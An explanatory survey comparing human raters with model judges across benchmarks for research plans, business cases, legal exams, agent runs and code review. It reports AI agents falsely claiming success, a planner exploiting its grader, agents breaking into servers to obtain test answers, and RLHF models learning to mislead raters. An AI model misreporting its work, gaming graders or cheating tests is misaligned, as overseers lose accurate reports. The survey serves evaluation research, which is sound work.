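Another possible reason is that the rubrics give little weight to appearance. OpenAI had earlier prompted GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by rendering files as images. The share of runs in which it inspected its products visually rose from 15% to 97%, serious formatting errors in slide decks became less common, and its win rate with experts rose by five percentage points. Gemini is about a year newer than GPT-5 and may produce a good layout without looking. Even so, a score that does not change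 when an agent can no longer see its pages may miss something that experts reward. Having experts compare Gemini's two sets of products would show whether it does.

### Research plans

Splitting work into criteria helped much less when the criteria required judgment. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write research plans. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans during training, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. Then 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each judgment.

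The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgments. Three model judges from 2025 compared the same plans:

| Judge | Agreement with the experts' majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

GPT-5 and Gemini have nearly the same raw agreement but very different kappas. The published figures imply that a majority of experts preferred the trained model's plan for about 74% of the goals, so a judge that always chose that plan would have matched Gemini's raw agreement. Gemini chose the trained model's plans more often than GPT-5 did, which raised the agreement expected by chance and so lowered its kappa. The majority vote of the three judges did worse than GPT-5 alone.

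The experts were often divided too. All three preferred the same plan for only 33 goals, choosing the trained model's plan for 31 and the other plan for 2. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan regardless of the goal, the expected counts would be about 34 and 3. The experts could give both plans the same score, which may hide some agreement, and GPT-5's kappa suggests that their majorities contained information about individual plans. Still, the evidence that the trained model is better is much stronger than the evidence for any single label.

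Each goal also had ten rubric items, and the experts considered 84% of them at least necessary for a good plan. However, the model judges agreed with the expert majority on whether a plan satisfied an item only 39–59% of the time. The judges failed 89–98% of the items that the experts failed, but passed only 22–49% of the items that the experts passed.

Much of this difference comes from how strictly each side graded. The experts had instructions to be strict and to fail an item if the plan had any weakness relevant to it, but in practice they tended to pass items that the plan addressed imperfectly. The model judges had to check every item against seven general guidelines, such as whether the solution was specific, well justified and cheap enough, and passed it only if they found no violation.

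The published rates for the trained model's plans imply that the experts' majority passed about 84% of the items and GPT-5 about 25%. At those rates, the two could agree on at most 41% of items, and they agreed on 40%, so the experts also passed nearly every item that GPT-5 passed. The kappa of 0.10 therefore mostly reflects GPT-5's much stricter standard and does not show that GPT-5 cannot recognize a good plan. However, GPT-5's pass rate is not a usable estimate of the experts' pass rate.

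The wording of the items makes such differences likely. For example, one item for a plan to improve software documentation requires a framework that can handle many tools without a significant increase in resources. The item gives no numbers, so raters must decide how many tools are enough and what increase is significant, as well as whether the plan's explanation is convincing. The model judges agreed with each other most on whether a plan covered everything in an item (kappas of about 0.57–0.63), and much less on whether it had overlooked a flaw or justified its approach (mostly below 0.35).

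The training also shows how a model can learn faults that its grader misses. This model learned to add complications that its grader, a copy of itself, did not penalize. Experts found the trained model's plans more thorough, but preferred them on feasibility only 36% of the time and on clarity 44%. During training, the grader kept giving the plans higher grades for efficient use of money and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, gave them lower ones.

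Supposedly human labels for such demanding work also need checking. In a pilot, Goel and colleagues caught an annotator using a language model. They then banned the practice and hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to help catch anyone who pasted the document into a chatbot.

### Business cases with a different rubric from each grader

Letting each expert write a separate rubric shows some of the disagreement that a shared rubric hides. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) uses 615 questions from business-school cases. One question is whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who does not fit its collaborative culture. Language models helped turn the instructors' solutions into rubrics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, graded the answers.

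For the validation, three people with experience in grading business cases each wrote a rubric before seeing an answer, then used it to grade the answer. They did both without seeing the automated rubric or score. Patel and colleagues report the results for ten answers that all three graded. The graders' rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average and differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria, even though the graders had the same case and instructor's solution. One answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

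The automated judge's score was within ten percentage points of a human grader's in 12 of 30 comparisons (40%), and two human graders' scores were that close in 14 of 30 (46.7%). Each set of 30 comparisons came from ten answers and three graders. The judge was 6.4 points more lenient on average, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human graders' scores. These results are consistent with the judge being as good as a human grader or considerably worse.

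After grading, the three people saw the automated judge's scores and reasoning. They called 96% of the scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they preferred the judge's score to their own or considered the two equivalent. The reasoning may have persuaded them in some cases, as GPT-4's explanations may have persuaded the MT-Bench raters who read them. The scores they gave beforehand are better evidence, but there are too few of them.

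Model rankings were more stable than individual scores. Patel and colleagues had three small models from different companies grade answers by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three judges ranked the models in the same order overall, but they agreed on the order for only 35% of individual questions. Agreement among the judges on three models doesn't show that experts would rank them the same way.

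How the criteria are combined into a score also affects what a reader concludes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88% of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only half of the questions. On the same two measures, which use the same verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash was seven and 18 points behind. A manager who will edit the answer may care about the average, while one who plans to send it to a client unedited may care about how often every criterion is met. Neither score counts false statements that no criterion covers, a weakness these rubrics share with HealthBench's.

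### German legal exams

Law schools have long known that experts grade the same work differently. In a German study by Hufeld, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. An exam's highest and lowest marks were 6.5 points apart on average, and only 42% of marks were within one point of the exam's mean. If the marks were roughly normally distributed, two randomly chosen graders would typically differ by about two points.

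*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) measured a model judge against this kind of variation. Its tasks require the student to identify a legal rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and state the result. Graders award points on ten dimensions, including whether the result is correct, whether the solution covers all the issues and how well it connects the rules to the facts. These dimensions give graders more guidance than being asked for an overall preference would, but graders still have to judge how good the reasoning is.

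For 15 of the tasks, the team selected one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person working with AI and one by a model. Three experts graded each of these 45 solutions without knowing who had written it. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same rubric and also received a reference solution. Its scores had a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 with the experts' scores.

Two of the six model judges, each from a different provider, passed the alternative annotator test on the human-written solutions. This evidence is limited because at most 30 of the 45 solutions were written by humans, and the test usually needs 50 to 100 items.

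Nagl and colleagues limit their claim to human-written solutions, and it may not hold for model-written ones. They point out that fluent writing can hide a missing step between a legal rule and the facts, and language models write fluently even when their reasoning has gaps. The judge could also be too harsh if a model takes another defensible route and loses marks for departing from the single reference solution. Yet the benchmark mainly uses the judge to grade thousands of model-written solutions. A developer who wants to use it that way needs to compare it separately with experts on model-written work, with enough solutions from each model to show whether the judge treats the models alike.

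## Multi-step agent runs judged by people and by models

An expert can usually compare two slide decks without knowing how they were made, but a rater often needs to know how an AI agent booked a restaurant or edited files on a user's computer, because the agent may have done harm along the way or reported a success that never happened. The rater therefore reads the trajectory, which usually contains a screenshot, the agent's action (such as a click or typed text) and its stated reasons for each step.

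To rate a run, a judge has to follow it from start to finish, work out which steps made progress, and check the final state against everything the user asked for. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, had people label every step of 305 runs on desktop computers. The runs averaged 55 steps, with a maximum of 149, and about 40% of the steps made no progress. Labeling one run took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

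### Outcome verdicts and step labels

An outcome verdict records whether the agent did what the user asked, while step labels record what each action contributed. Step labels predict the outcome less reliably for agents than for proofs, because an agent can usually undo a wrong click, whereas one false step in a proof can invalidate the conclusion.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes a run that shows how human and model judgments can differ. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right product, a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs, put it in the cart and told the user what it had found, but never checked out. GPT-4o, used as a judge, marked the run as successful and wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

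Suppose the task has four subgoals: open the cereal category, find the right box, add it to the cart, and check out. The first row below is the actual run, and the other three are invented.

| Run | Step-level rater | Outcome-level rater |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the right cereal in the cart and stops | 3 of 4 subgoals completed | Fail |
| Clicks a disabled button 40 times | No subgoal completed, no progress | Fail |
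| Browses toys for 30 steps, then buys the right cereal | 4 of 4 completed, 30 steps without progress | Pass |
| Buys the right cereal and a second product | 4 of 4 completed, one harmful step | Pass or fail, depending on whether the rater looks for extras |

The outcome verdict is the same for the first two agents, although one only had to check out to succeed. It also doesn't show the wasted steps in the third run. Real agents waste steps too. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. Step labels might also have prevented GPT-4o's mistake, because a rater who has to mark the step where the agent placed the order will notice that there isn't one.

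Judging only the outcome can also reward agents for cheating. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into other organizations' servers to get the answers to a test. A rater who saw only the answers would have passed the agents.

### Web agents in 2025

AgentRewardBench was an early test of how well model judges rate whole runs. Six web-agent researchers labelled 1,302 runs by four agents, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. A second annotator relabelled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common kinds of website, and agreed with the first about success on 89.3% of them. Given the success rate the researchers reported, this agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78.

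None of the 12 model judges had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs they passed had failed according to the experts. Many benchmarks instead use rules, which are small programs written for each task to check the result. The published rates make it possible to work out how both methods did on 310 WebArena runs:

| | Runs passed | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
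|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 119 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | 151 | 45 | 13 | 81% | 0.62 |
| Rules | 81 | 17 | 55 | 77% | 0.48 |

The rules marked almost half of the successful runs as failures, often over trivial differences. One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence failed because the rule accepted only the words "Acadia National Park". The judge more often made the opposite mistake of passing unsuccessful runs. A developer who trains an agent on the runs that pass would therefore lose many good examples by using the rules and include many bad ones by using the judge.

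The rules and the judge also both wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, slightly ahead of GPT-4o on the WebArena tasks. The experts found that GPT-4o succeeded on 42% of the tasks and Qwen on 33%. The judge overestimated Qwen's success rate by 19 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 8, so subtracting the same amount from every agent's score would not have corrected the order.

Some of the false passes happened because the judge accepted the agent's incorrect account of its actions. In one task, a user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had chosen the right one, and the judge repeated this claim. In another, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this too.

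Model judges were even less useful for detecting side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run as having side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

### How the evidence changes the verdict

Lù and colleagues also varied what they gave the judge, GPT-4o mini, about the last page. Every version included the agent's reasoning, and some added a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text listing of the page's elements), or both.

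| Evidence about the last page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

Either view of the last page helped, but both together were no better overall than one. Precision stayed low throughout, perhaps because the last page often doesn't show what went wrong earlier.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside et al., 2026) tested a larger difference in evidence. The benchmark simulates an iPhone whose 26 apps all hold data about the same fictional user. Four people graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 against a total of 1,094 criteria and decided whether each run had succeeded. GPT-5.4 Mini judged the same runs in two ways, either with all the screenshots and actions together or with each step in a separate request that included only one screenshot.

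| | Whole run | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on success | 89% (kappa 0.77) | 80% (kappa 0.61) |
| Agreement on criteria | 86% (kappa 0.69) | 81% (kappa 0.51) |
| Criteria wrongly passed | 79 | 188 |
| Criteria wrongly failed | 69 | about 20 |

The judge given single screenshots passed roughly half of the criteria that people had failed, compared with about a fifth when given the whole run.

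A judge needs more than one screen to check some criteria. One task asks the agent to look up a restaurant order, find the matching bank charge and emailed receipt, and write down any difference in price. A note of "no difference" looks fine on its own, but a judge can only tell whether it is true by comparing it with the earlier screens.

But missing evidence may not be the whole explanation, because the two methods also combined verdicts differently. The step-by-step method counted a criterion as met if the judge passed it at any step, even if the agent later undid the work. If the judge wrongly passed an unmet criterion on just 2% of screenshots, and these errors were independent, it would pass about half of all unmet criteria over an average run of 34 steps. Testing a version that judged screenshots one at a time but required more than one pass per criterion would have helped separate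 the two causes.

The kappa of 0.77 also can't be compared with agreement between people, because only one person graded each run. Agreement between the judge and individual graders ranged from 0.64 to 0.92, but each person graded only 26 to 47 runs, so much of this spread could be due to chance.

Model judges differ in reliability even when they all see the whole run. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people at a kappa of 0.79 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.68. GPT-5.4, the larger version of the judge that Jang and colleagues chose, reached only 0.51. It failed about half of the runs that people had passed and passed only one that people had failed. The chosen judge also agreed less with people about other agents, with kappas of 0.49 on runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. These two figures are uncertain because each is based on only 32 runs.

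### Labelling subgoals step by step

Each OSWorld-Pro task has about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. For every step, the annotator records which subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress on it, and whether the step completes it.

In the guidelines' example, a user wants a new slide titled "Closing remarks" at the end of a presentation. When the agent clicks the button for a new slide, its subgoal is to add a slide. The step counts as progress if the slide appears, and as completion only if the slide is fully in place. Checking the slide again afterwards would normally count as neither. If a bug in the program prevented new slides, the subgoal would be infeasible, and no step could make progress on it.

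A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's work. The table compares the reviewers with the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, which received the whole run in one request. The step scores are macro-F1, and each label counts only if the judge also got the preceding labels right.

| Level | Judge | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Step: which subgoal | 97.0 | 98.4 |
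| Step: feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Step: progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Step: completed | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Step: mean of the four | 82.0 | 95.4 |
| Subgoal: completed by the end of the run | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Task: share of subgoals completed | 93.0 | 96.0 |

(The subgoal score is the percentage of correct verdicts. The task score is 100 minus the average error, in percentage points.)

The judge labels individual steps poorly but nearly matches the reviewers on subgoals, because a subgoal counts as completed if the judge marks completion at any step. Mistakes about progress don't affect this result. A developer can therefore rely on the judge almost as much as on a person to tell how far an agent got, but not to reward individual steps during training.

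The judge's main error on feasibility was labelling infeasible subgoals as feasible. People labelled the subgoal infeasible on 15.3% of steps, and the judge did so on 5.1%. More reasoning made this worse. Without reasoning, the same model labelled the subgoal infeasible on 9.7% of steps and scored 67.5 on feasibility, but it scored only 67.8 on completion, compared with 94.3 with the most reasoning.

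Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. If an agent can't find an option in a menu, the option may not exist, or it may be in a submenu the agent hasn't opened. If a step adds a feature to a program but also a bug, a rater could defend labeling it as progress or not. The reviewers still scored over 90 on both labels, so the rules must settle most such cases. The annotators had several pages of these rules, while the judge's published prompt contains only two questions, whether the subgoal is feasible and whether the step makes progress. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in instructions. Giving the judge the annotators' guidelines would test that.

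Judging all 305 runs cost about $250, compared with more than 5,000 hours of human work for the whole annotation project. A request could contain hundreds of screenshots, and the team only got this to work with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, so they could not check the results with a judge from another company. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked four Claude models above itself, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a smaller bias towards its own runs.

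The benchmark's headline score counts only tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, so small error rates in judging subgoals compound, as they would with MKA's rubrics. If the errors are independent, the judge gets all nine subgoals of a task right only 58% of the time, compared with 67% for a human reviewer. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, which would raise both figures. Even so, the leading models are only a few points apart, so their order is uncertain.

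### A judge that was stricter than the experts

Disagreements between people and a model judge are easiest to interpret if both had the same information. Otherwise, the judge may have reasoned badly or lacked the decisive fact. In AgentRewardBench, for example, the experts could open the website when the screenshots were not enough, but the model judges could not.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, August 2026) is an Apple benchmark for agents that read images and then act by calling software tools, for example to fill a shopping cart. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reads the whole conversation, including every tool call and its result, which leaves less to guess. A run passes only if the agent completed the task, followed the instructions, used the tools validly, caused no side effects and gave accurate information.

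Three experts labelled the same 100 runs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. The judge agreed with the experts' majority label on 86% of runs, with a kappa of 0.71. The experts' kappa implies that two experts agreed on about 89% of runs, and that an average expert agreed with the majority on about 95%, though the majority includes that expert's own vote.

Unlike the judges in AgentRewardBench, this one was too strict. It passed only 2 of the 56 runs that the experts had failed, but it failed 12 of the 44 that they had passed. Ma and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as lower bounds. The best agent, Claude 4.5 Opus, has a success rate of 48.8% according to the judge. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, as described earlier for pass rates, raises this to about 65%. The correction is rough, since it relies on only 44 runs that the experts passed and assumes that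 the judge's error rates are the same for every agent. But it suggests that the judge's strictness may explain the finding that every model fails more than half of the tasks.

The benchmark also has a program that compares the final state of the simulated apps with the expected one and gives partial credit. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning had almost the same success rate (about 36%), but their final-state scores were 0.62 and 0.81. An agent that often gets one field wrong can score well on the final state and still fail most runs. The program can't replace the judge because it doesn't check whether the agent told the user the truth, but it is better suited to measuring how close a failed run came to succeeding.

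### Definite criteria and matters of judgment

The closest agreement comes from a benchmark with narrow criteria. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulated iPhone from iOSWorld but leaves details out of the requests. A user might say "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can infer the restaurant from past bookings, but it has to ask what time and for how many guests.

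The benchmark fixes the intended restaurant, time and party size in advance and gives them to the judge, so whether a booking suits the user becomes a matter of fact rather than taste. On 100 runs, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of whole-task verdicts (kappa 0.94). In iOSWorld, the corresponding kappas were 0.69 and 0.77. The factual criteria may explain much of the improvement, but Ning and colleagues also used a newer judge and about five criteria per task instead of eight.

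Even with definite criteria, an agent can reach a correct outcome through a bad decision, such as guessing the number of guests and happening to be right. iPrefBench therefore also scores whether the agent asked for information it could not otherwise know. By default, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, obtained only 44% of this information by asking but got 51% of the choices that depended on it right, so some of its correct choices must have been guesses. The judge also agreed closely with people about these questions (kappas of 0.82 and 0.90).

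In iOSWorld, the judge made no errors on 27 criteria about tapping or selecting something, but erred on about 15% of the criteria about whether the agent had reported something correctly. People also have more room for interpretation on the reporting criteria, as with the rubrics for research plans.

Such judgments are unavoidable in *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where an agent plans a trip in a group chat with several simulated travellers whose wishes conflict. Programs score everything that has a definite answer, including whether the trip is physically possible and how evenly it serves the group. They calculate fairness by dividing the least satisfied traveller's satisfaction score by the most satisfied traveller's, so scores of 10, 8 and 4 give a fairness of 40%.

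A model judge scores the rest, such as how well the agent handled conflicts and whether the plan considers the needs of children and elderly travellers. It is told to ignore anything the programs already check. The judge therefore doesn't have to do arithmetic, but it has to answer the questions on which people are most likely to disagree. One rater might find a long lunch break considerate towards a grandfather, while another might think the morning walk was already too much for him.

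For qualities like these, a study needs scores from several people, and it has to measure people and the judge in the same way. Suppose three people rate a plan 2, 3 and 5. Their median is 3, and their average distance from it is 1 point, but each person's score helped set that median. The average distance between each score and the midpoint of the other two is 1.7 points. A judge 1.3 points from the median would look worse than people on the first measure, even though it may be just as close to the group as any of its members.

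## Code and long texts in which human raters miss errors

Researchers can measure how often human raters are right about code by running tests, and about summaries by planting errors and checking whether raters find them, instead of assuming the raters are right. They can't do this for a question like whether a holiday plan is considerate towards a grandfather, because no outside fact settles it. Measuring accuracy matters for training because raters who all miss the same error still agree with each other, and a reward model trained on their labels learns to reward outputs that look right.

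*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) contains a typical example. A user wants a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution works out the file's full path and checks that it starts with "/safedir". This looks fine and works in most cases, but "/safedir_old/passwords" also starts with "/safedir", so the function would open that file even though it is in a different folder.

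### How often raters approved wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured raters' errors in judging the outputs of small models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, while reading the whole passage would have taken about 15. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The benchmark's tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether the program was actually correct.

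For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
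|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, but the share that were correct hardly rose. Raters spent slightly more time on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the rise in approval. These programs were harder to read, and the incorrect ones often passed every test the rater wrote. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed all of the rater's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's, while the program written before RLHF failed the rater's first test but passed 58% of the benchmark's.

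The programming data also show that choosing a judge by its agreement with people can lead to the wrong choice. Two raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. The rule that checked only the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, while the full set of tests, which gave the true verdict, had a correlation of only 0.49.

Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that the policy lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passage. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer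 model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the cuts and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result also seems to depend on the model. They repeated only the Arena version of the experiment and did not repeat the human evaluation.

The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many companies also shorten texts in training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. The critics found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task were also cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

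The dispute is about why the trained models became more misleading, and it doesn't affect the finding that raters approved 30–47% of wrong outputs even before RLHF. The tasks were difficult and the time limits tight, but many preference labels come from people who spend even less time. Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness, and when those policies were wrong, they misled raters far less often.

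### Critiques that point raters to errors

One remedy is to have a model look for errors and show them to the rater. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some summaries contained a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice. Raters had no time limit and were supposed to list every flaw they could think of. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they also saw up to eight critiques by a model.

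Help from model critiques did not noticeably lower the quality of the critiques raters gave. The people who wrote the summaries considered 71% of critiques valid when raters had help and 73% when they did not. But raters gave more critiques with help. The published figures imply that valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. Raters left about 85% of the model critiques they used unedited.

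The critiques also lowered raters' average grade for summaries written by the model, from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries had no planted flaws, so it is unclear how much of the drop was justified.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's programs and recorded them. Other contractors from the same pool, which also supplied ChatGPT's training labels, then reviewed the programs. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. The researchers think the reviewers caught fewer mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they did not know the relevant libraries.

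CriticGPT also raised false alarms, either trivial complaints or invented bugs, much more often than people did, although less often than ChatGPT. For the "/safedir" function, CriticGPT identified the real flaw but also objected that the function opened files only for reading. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working without help. Longer critiques include more real bugs and more invented ones, and the team did not know which balance would produce the best training labels.

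CriticGPT also checked answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer and the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% appears to cover only answers in which it had reported a problem. The critiques may also have persuaded some raters, as may have happened when MT-Bench raters changed their votes after reading GPT-4's reasons.

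Finding more bugs does not guarantee better preference labels. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. Tests had already shown which one was. Critiques from an early critic model did not significantly improve the contractors' choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak for these problems, since ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct solution while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug.

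OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to add AI critics to its labelling process. Labels that its trainers have produced since then may therefore reflect a model's judgment as well as a person's.

### Bugs that reviewers caught and bugs they missed

CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained programs, but newer review agents can search an entire codebase. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 1,000 past changes to public software projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the project accepted the change, and the other half were found only afterward.

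The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found later, counting only the five comments it ranked as most serious. This shows that an agent can catch many bugs that human reviewers miss, although it misses about a fifth of those they catch. It does not show whether agents or people are better reviewers overall, because the researchers selected the first group from bugs that people had caught and the second from bugs they had missed.

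Agents are also improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, the February 2026 model, found 47.7% of the bugs, and Opus 5, the July model, found 71.9%. Results were up to 25.5 points lower on another 800 changes from a large company's private code, where confirming a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The agents sometimes relied on misleading comments in the code, as a hurried person could. The benchmark counts only known bugs, so it does not directly measure false alarms.

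Agreement with human reviewers would be a poor measure of an agent's usefulness. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that human reviewers had made about the same changes. However, about 40% of the issues that only ChatGPT raised were meaningful. A score based on matching human comments would have counted these as errors, along with the other 60%, which would have wasted a developer's time.

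OpenAI runs automated review on all of its internal code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that AI systems now write more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reports that 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive, but warns that developers may rely too much on the reviews. A positive reaction shows that a developer liked a comment, which is weaker evidence of a real bug than a test that confirms it.

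### When raters copy the model's mistakes

An AI-generated code review can direct a human reviewer's attention without improving the final review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with planted problems. Those who started from a review by ChatGPT kept 89% of the issues it had listed, but found no more high-severity issues than developers who started without one.

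*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and a Google DeepMind model judged the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences, using labels from high-quality human raters as the reference. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the ordinary raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the model on 60.5%.

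The researchers then tried several kinds of help on these 280 sentences. Showing raters only the model's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the model had judged correctly, but did not change it significantly on sentences the model had misjudged (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate where the model was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. The most accurate method used the model's verdict when the model was confident and the majority vote of raters with quotations when it was not, and was right on 91.3% of all sentences.

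After more practice, raters' individual accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

A larger study shows that AI help can raise agreement without improving accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items with known answers, including factual questions and potentially unsafe plans by AI agents. In one version, raters chose from up to three answers suggested by a Claude Sonnet model. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into parts and filled in those for which it had high confidence. The figures below are for the most common answer among three raters, and the last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

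| | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Task in parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Raters right, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Raters right where the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Raters right where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Raters and model both right or both wrong, without help | 72% | 73% |
| Raters and model both right or both wrong, with help | 82% | 85% |

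When raters saw Sonnet's suggestions, they became slightly less accurate, and the share of items on which they and the model were both right or both wrong rose by ten percentage points. A developer who validated Sonnet against these raters would see higher agreement and might conclude that Sonnet was a better judge, even though the raters had moved towards the model. The raters also corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes, and correcting mistakes is the main reason to have people check a model's work.

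The study did not separate the effect of help from other differences between the conditions. The assistants also had no web search on factual questions, which the comparison models had, so better assistants might do less harm. But raters often failed to use correct information they were given. On two datasets, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. They did not know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they must have found the wrong answers convincing for other reasons.

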